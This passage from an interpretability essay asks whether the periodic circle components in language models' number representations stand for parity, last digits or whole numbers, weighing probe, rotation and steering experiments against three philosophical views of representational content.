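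A Fourier analysis would show the same peak at period 2 in both cases. The peak's height depends on the difference between the total of the odd numbers' positions and the total of the even numbers' positions, which is 6 − 1 = 5 when B = 0.1 and 105 − 100 = 5 when B = 10. Parity is nevertheless easy to read when B = 0.1 and almost impossible to read with a single cut when B = 10.

Peaks still matter because, without a wave that repeats every T numbers, the embeddings for each remainder modulo T have the same average, so a probe that relies on differences between averages cannot tell the remainders apart. But for the probe to work, the embeddings of numbers with the same remainder must also lie fairly close together in the directions that separate the remainders. In the LSTM, they vary so much in those directions that the remainders overlap.

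Fu and colleagues made the LSTM's remainders partly readable with a small change to its design. They added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as in transformers. On their 100-point scale, probe scores rose from chance to 85 for remainders modulo 2 and to 39 for remainders modulo 10.

The training text also matters. The researchers trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. The peaks remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. In another version, they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated documents, and the score for remainders modulo 10 fell from 85 to 29. So the frequencies of numbers are enough to produce the peaks, but how well probes can read remainders depends largely on the words and other numbers around each number.

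Even in the best transformer, some remainders are easier to read than others. The probes did best modulo 2 and 10, scored only 64 modulo 5 and 35 modulo 4, and stayed near chance modulo 3, 7 and 9.

These results weaken any argument that infers what a network computes directly from a peak. They weaken the evidence from experiments on GPT-2-XL and Llama less, since researchers in those experiments removed periodic components and specific errors followed.

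### Turning one circle by itself

A component can also pass the probe test without affecting the answer. Dai and Fan looked for circles in six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters as they counted identical items. They could read the count's position on a period-10 circle at the last layer of all six models. In four of them, inferring the position from a straight line that tracks the count worked at least as well.

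They then rotated the period-10 circle by one to nine steps of 36°, each of which should raise the last digit by one. The answer changed in 0 to 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to one with the last digit the rotation should have produced. Rotating a random plane changed the answer as often.

Two further tests gave the same result. Deleting the periodic directions changed none of the 20 answers that Dai and Fan checked in each model. Copying those directions from a prompt with a different count never made the model give that count's answer. Deleting other directions did change answers. At most 6 of the 20 stayed the same when the researchers deleted the directions that the output weights use to score the answer tokens. Dai and Fan conclude that the periodic features vary with the count but don't produce the answer.

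Turning the period-10 circle alone would not always change the answer, because the other circles still encode the old count. But if the answer were determined by the equal-weight scores of a four-circle helix, it would change for five of the nine turns, those of three to seven steps. It changed in only six of 180 prompts, far below that rate, so the period-10 circle does not determine the answer at the last layer of these models.

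The result is less informative about the middle layers, where Llama does its addition. By the last layer, any circle that helped find the answer has already done so, and only the output weights still act on the state. In three of the six models, Dai and Fan could shift the answer by editing the running count at the items' positions, but only at middle layers. They didn't turn the period-10 circle there.

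The way some models write numbers is also a problem. If a model writes 47 as two tokens, the state that Dai and Fan edited controls only the 4, but turning the period-10 circle should mainly affect the 7, which the model writes afterward.

Feucht and colleagues changed Llama's answers by editing its circles. For a question such as "What is four months after March?", they set the circles to 6 instead of 7 and expected June instead of July. The edits generally moved the answers toward the new total, on plain sums as well as on months, weekdays and hours. But they made these edits at layer 18, moved all the circles relevant to the task together, and made them ten times their usual size. They suggest that circles of normal size may not be enough to override what the later layers compute.

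## Do the periodic components represent parity or the last digit?

The number 87 is odd, ends in 7 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each of these facts goes with a position on one of the helix's circles:

| Period | Angle of 87 | Numbers below 100 at that position | Possible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | All 50 odd numbers | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 2, 7, 12 and so on, 20 in all | Ends in 2 or 7 |
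| 10 | 252° | 7, 17, 27 and so on, 10 in all | Ends in 7 |
| 100 | 313.2° | 87 | 87, or "the last two digits are 87" |

On what I'll call the parts view, each circle has the content listed in the last column. The state for 87 then contains several small claims about a number, and each can be true or false.

According to the whole view, only the complete state represents anything, and it represents the number 87. The circles are coordinates, like the digits of a phone number, each of which helps identify a phone without describing it.

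On the use view, a circle has its own content only where later processing uses it separately, so it can have that content in one task and not in another. The period-2 component might represent "odd" when a model answers whether 87 is odd, but be only a coordinate of the number when the model copies 87 from one line to the next.

### Why the arithmetic doesn't decide

The information in the short-period components overlaps, because a number's last digit determines both its parity and its remainder after division by 5. If the period-10 component represents that a number ends in 7, that already implies the number is odd, so the period-2 component seems redundant.

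The period-10 component implies parity but doesn't make it easy to use. A neuron that applies a single cutoff to a weighted sum divides the period-10 circle with a straight line. Odd and even numbers alternate around the circle, so the line puts at most six of the ten positions on the correct side. Even with the period-5 and period-100 circles added, no such neuron can sort all the numbers from 0 to 99 into odd and even, but one neuron can do it with the period-2 component.

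Some designed number codes have no component with period 2. Barman and colleagues gave language models a number encoder whose waves have periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and other powers of ten, but not 2 or 5. The code still determines whether a whole number is odd, but a network needs further computation to extract that information.

The parts view has a deeper problem, which is that circles are only one way to divide up a state. Consider a component that is 1 for every number ending in 7 and 0 for all others. It is a sum of waves:

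ends-in-7(n) = (1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ + 2 cos 3θ + 2 cos 4θ + cos 5θ)/10, where θ = 2π(n − 7)/10

The last term, cos 5θ, is the period-2 wave. There are ten of these on-off components, one for each last digit, and other weighted sums of them give back all the waves. So the same information can be written as ten on-off components or as circles. No single on-off component represents "odd", and no circle by itself has an on-off signal for "ends in 7".

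Williams and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a network's states into simpler features. Depending on the settings, researchers get a few coarse features or many fine ones, and they have no principled way to choose between them. A defender of the parts view has to explain why the circles are the right parts, whereas on the use view the right parts are the ones that later steps use.

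### Numerals, remainders and grid cells

In the numeral "87", the 7 contributes seven to a total of eighty-seven. The numeral doesn't mean that its last digit is 7, any more than the word "cat" means that it ends in "t". But someone who wants to know whether 87 is odd can look at the 7 and ignore the 8. This fits the use view well.

The phrase "ends in 7" is ambiguous. It can mean that the last character of a numeral is 7, or that the number leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by ten. The base-9 numeral for 87 is 106, which ends in 6, but the number still leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by ten.

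Some electronic circuits store numbers only as remainders, a scheme called a residue number system. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the code for 87 is (0, 2, 3), and no other number from 0 to 104 has that code. The circuit adds two numbers by adding each pair of remainders separately, with no carries between them. Engineers choose these moduli because they share no factors, and usually nobody cares whether 87 is a multiple of 3. The whole view seems right here, at least until someone adds a step that finds multiples of 3 by checking for a 0 in the first position. No single remainder gives the parity of 87, although the three together determine it.

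Trained networks can learn something similar. In the networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on addition modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds the same way to numbers that are 6 apart, although the task doesn't require remainders modulo 6. The neuron is active for one remainder modulo 6 and its two neighbors, so it narrows down the answer without identifying the exact remainder.

Grid cells in the brains of rats and other mammals provide a further comparison. Each cell fires at regularly spaced places as the animal moves. The cells form modules with different spacings, and the activity of a single module narrows the animal's position only to a set of regularly spaced places. Suppose that along a straight track one module's activity repeats every 40 cm and another's every 50 cm. When the rat is at 130 cm, the first module's activity is also consistent with 10, 50, 90 and 170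 cm, and the second's with 30, 80 and 180 cm. Within the first two meters, only 130 cm is consistent with both.

Nothing in the rat's surroundings repeats every 40 cm, so there is little reason to say that module represents anything on its own. Much the same is true of the period-5 circle, since people rarely group numbers that end in 2 with numbers that end in 7. But odd house numbers are often on one side of the street and many prices end in 9, so there is some reason for a model trained on text to track parity and last digits.

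### Four tests for a separate content

A component has a good claim to a content such as "odd" if it passes four tests:

- Covariation: the component changes when the property changes.
- Use: later steps treat the component as a sign of that property.
- Separate error: the component can be wrong while the others are right.
- Reuse: the same component serves in tasks about that property alone.

The tests for covariation and use resemble two of Lee and Calder's conditions for structural representations, that they match in structure and that they guide behavior. Lee and Calder's condition on error is stricter, because the system itself must be able to detect the mistake.

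### Covariation

Language models pass this test. Fu and colleagues found that probes recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

The states also vary with a number's digits. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained a separate circular probe for each base-10 digit. On numbers held out of training, the probes recovered all the digits 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. Probes for digits in most other bases were right less than 20% of the time. A probe that placed all the numbers up to 2,000 on one circle was right less than 1% of the time.

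We can't determine from these results what the period-100 circle represents. A tens-digit circle would put every number from 80 to 89 at 288°, whereas the helix's circle spreads them from 288° to 320.4°. If a probe turns the helix's circle back by 16.2°, each number lies within 16.2° of the position for its tens digit. These positions are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the right digit. The same circle therefore fits "the tens digit is 8" and "roughly 87", along with the two contents in the table.

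### Use

The best evidence about the last digit comes from attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found these heads in language models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find ten features in Pythia-1.4B, one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is present in the model's states for "2", "32" and "172", and also for "second", "twelve" and "February". Given only this feature, the successor head raises the scores of numbers ending in 3. Since "February" contains no written 2, the feature can't simply stand for a character in the text.

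Gould and colleagues then replaced the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in the state for "fifth", and the head favored "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such swaps worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers from 20 to 29. The swaps failed for weekdays and letters.

This is good evidence that a later step uses part of the state as the last digit. But that part is an on-off feature for a digit, and by the formula above, such a feature combines several waves. So if anything here represents "ends in 2", it is a group of components that includes periods 2, 5 and 10, not the period-10 circle alone.

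The main evidence for parity is that removing Llama's two period-2 neurons moved probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity. The model was evidently using the period-2 component to rule those answers out. However, the whole view also predicts this, because a coordinate serves to rule out other numbers.

A successful intervention can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines a feature that supposedly records whether a two-digit sum needs a carry. Changing the feature should turn the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 into 81. The paper classes this feature among those that can control the output through a spurious pathway, one the model doesn't normally use for that purpose.

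In some models, later steps may not use the circles. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Google's Gemma 4 12B, which writes one digit at a time. They found 22 directions in a late layer that let them replace one answer with another. The 11 directions closest to the periodic waves produced only 23% of the full effect and the other 11 produced 7%, so the full effect required both sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 11 most wave-like directions produced 84%.

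The Gemma result favors the whole view, at least for circles. This may be partly because an intervention counted as a success only if the model wrote the complete number, so a set of directions that carried one digit correctly would still have failed. But when Juan and colleagues tried to steer Gemma using the waves directly, the intended number was the model's top prediction only about 5% of the time, compared with 52% in Llama.

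### Separate error

When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit of the answer, often not the last one. They also asked it to compare numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong 6% of the time when the difference was in the units, 3% when it was in the tens and 8% when it was in the hundreds. The model was no better at judging a gap of at least 100 than a gap of less than 10, which is hard to explain if it compares only overall size.

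The successor heads make errors of this kind too. When Gould and colleagues swapped in a lower digit for numbers in the twenties, the result had the right last digit but was ten too high in two-thirds of cases.

A written answer with the right last digit also has the right parity, so a model can't get the parity wrong and the last digit right. It can get the parity right and the last digit wrong, as when it answers 85 instead of 87. GPT-2-XL, for instance, still got the parity right with only its period-2 wave. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find a parity error with the last digit intact.

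### Reuse

Gould and colleagues trained a probe to read the last digit from states for numerals, then tried it on number words, ordinals, months, weekdays and letters. The probe gave the correct last digit of the item's place in its sequence for 94 of 102 items. Feucht and colleagues found something similar in Llama's addition neurons, where one period-10 neuron responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00.

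Several tasks use these components, but none of them depends on the last digit alone. Finding the month seven months after June requires the whole total, 13, and even counting from 29 to 30 requires the 2 as well as the 9.

The correct answer to GPT-J's "a modulo 2" prompts depends only on parity, but in the patching test on those prompts, a polynomial that couldn't represent parity scored nearly as well. A better experiment would remove only the period-2 component and then ask the model whether the number is odd.

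### A state for an odd number that ends in 4

The views differ most clearly over a state whose components are inconsistent. Suppose we take a helix state for 89 and rotate its period-10 circle by half a turn, from the position for 9 to the position for 4. The period-5 circle is consistent with this new position, because 4 and 9 leave the same remainder when divided by 5. But the period-2 circle is still at the position for odd numbers, and 4 is even.

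On the parts view, the state now contains a contradiction, since no number is both odd and ends in 4. On the whole view, it is a damaged code, like a numeral with a smudged digit, and the remaining issue is which number the later layers will take it for. The clock's scoring rule, with all four circles weighted equally, gives these scores:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
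|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| 85 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 3.09 |
| 89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 93 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 3.09 |

The joint winners are 85 and 93. Both are odd, and their last digits are next to 4.

Such states exist only because the circles overlap. The three small circles have 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 combinations of positions, but only ten of these correspond to whole numbers. In a residue system with only the moduli 2 and 5, every combination is valid, and changing the parity of a number that ends in 9 produces the correct code for one that ends in 4. Engineers sometimes add extra remainders to a residue system so that a mismatch reveals an error. A language model could in principle use its overlapping circles in the same way, which would help it meet Lee and Calder's condition on error. The scoring rule, however,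 adds up the scores and produces a compromise instead of using the mismatch to detect an error.

Levy and Geva came close to running this experiment. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375+0=", which it normally answers by repeating the number. At layer 3, they rotated the circle for one digit by half a turn, which should raise or lower that digit by 5, and enlarged the circle 19-fold. For the units digit, the model produced the exact intended number 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. About half of the answers were close to it, for example off by one.

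An unchanged period-2 component can't explain most of the near misses. It could explain some of them when 5 is added, because adding 5 changes a number's parity and missing the target by one changes it back. But adding 50 or 500 doesn't change parity, and the tens and hundreds digits gave much the same results, with 10% and 15% of answers exact and about half close. Turning the period-2 and period-10 circles together would be a better test. If exact answers became more common, the unchanged period-2 component had been causing some of the errors.

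Juan and colleagues created a different kind of conflict in Gemma. They separated the directions that the output weights read when choosing the next digit from 13 hidden directions that those weights can't read. They then combined the readable part of the state for one number, such as 52, with the hidden part of the state for another, such as 67. In 51.6% of cases, the model wrote the hybrid, which is 57 in this example. The hidden part contained enough information to identify the whole number fairly well, but the model used it only for the last digit. The use view explains this result more easily than the other views do, although these parts aren't circles.

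Researchers could decide between the views of the circles by taking the state that is odd and ends in 4 and asking the model whether the number is odd and what its last digit is. The answers "odd" and "4" would show that a separate step uses each component. The answers "odd" and "5" would suggest that the model first converts the state to a single number.

### How strong is the case for each circle?

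The evidence is strongest for the last digit, because successor heads use it across several kinds of sequence and models often get one digit wrong at a time. The evidence is weaker for the period-10 circle by itself. When Dai and Fan rotated that circle at the last layer of six models, the last digit never changed as expected.

There is moderate evidence that the period-2 component represents parity. It makes parity available to a single neuron, and Llama uses it to separate neighboring answers. But we lack evidence that a model relies on it when the task is only to determine whether a number is odd.

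The period-5 circle has the weakest case for representing a property on its own. One of its positions corresponds to multiples of 5, which people care about, but the other four have no obvious use except when combined with parity to give the last digit. I would treat this circle as a coordinate.

The period-100 circle is hard to interpret because it could represent too many things. Feucht and colleagues found that, of their four tasks, only plain addition made much use of it, and they note that only plain addition has totals above 100. That can't be the full explanation, because 14 and 114 have the same position on the circle. It seems safest to say that the circle represents rough size, since GPT-2-XL's errors without long waves were multiples of 10.

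### Being odd and being 1 modulo 2

Even if the period-2 component represents parity, it may not represent numbers in modular arithmetic. When we call 87 odd, we describe a natural number. Arithmetic modulo 2, or Z/2, is a different number system whose only members are 0 and 1, and in which 1 + 1 = 0. The 1 in Z/2 is itself a number, not a property of 87, because Z/2 has no separate 87.

Parity and Z/2 have the same addition table, since odd plus odd is even just as 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2. Which one a component represents depends on the other components around it. In the helix, a line and three other circles indicate which number is odd, so the component can represent that number's parity. A network trained only to add 0 and 1 modulo 2 would have no such additional components, and the natural reading of its states would be Z/2.

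Llama's two parity neurons don't implement the full addition table of Z/2 either, because neither is active when both numbers are odd, the only case in which addition modulo 2 wraps around. The model must still get the parity of those sums right, but that doesn't require a second number system, because two odd numbers also make an even number in ordinary addition.
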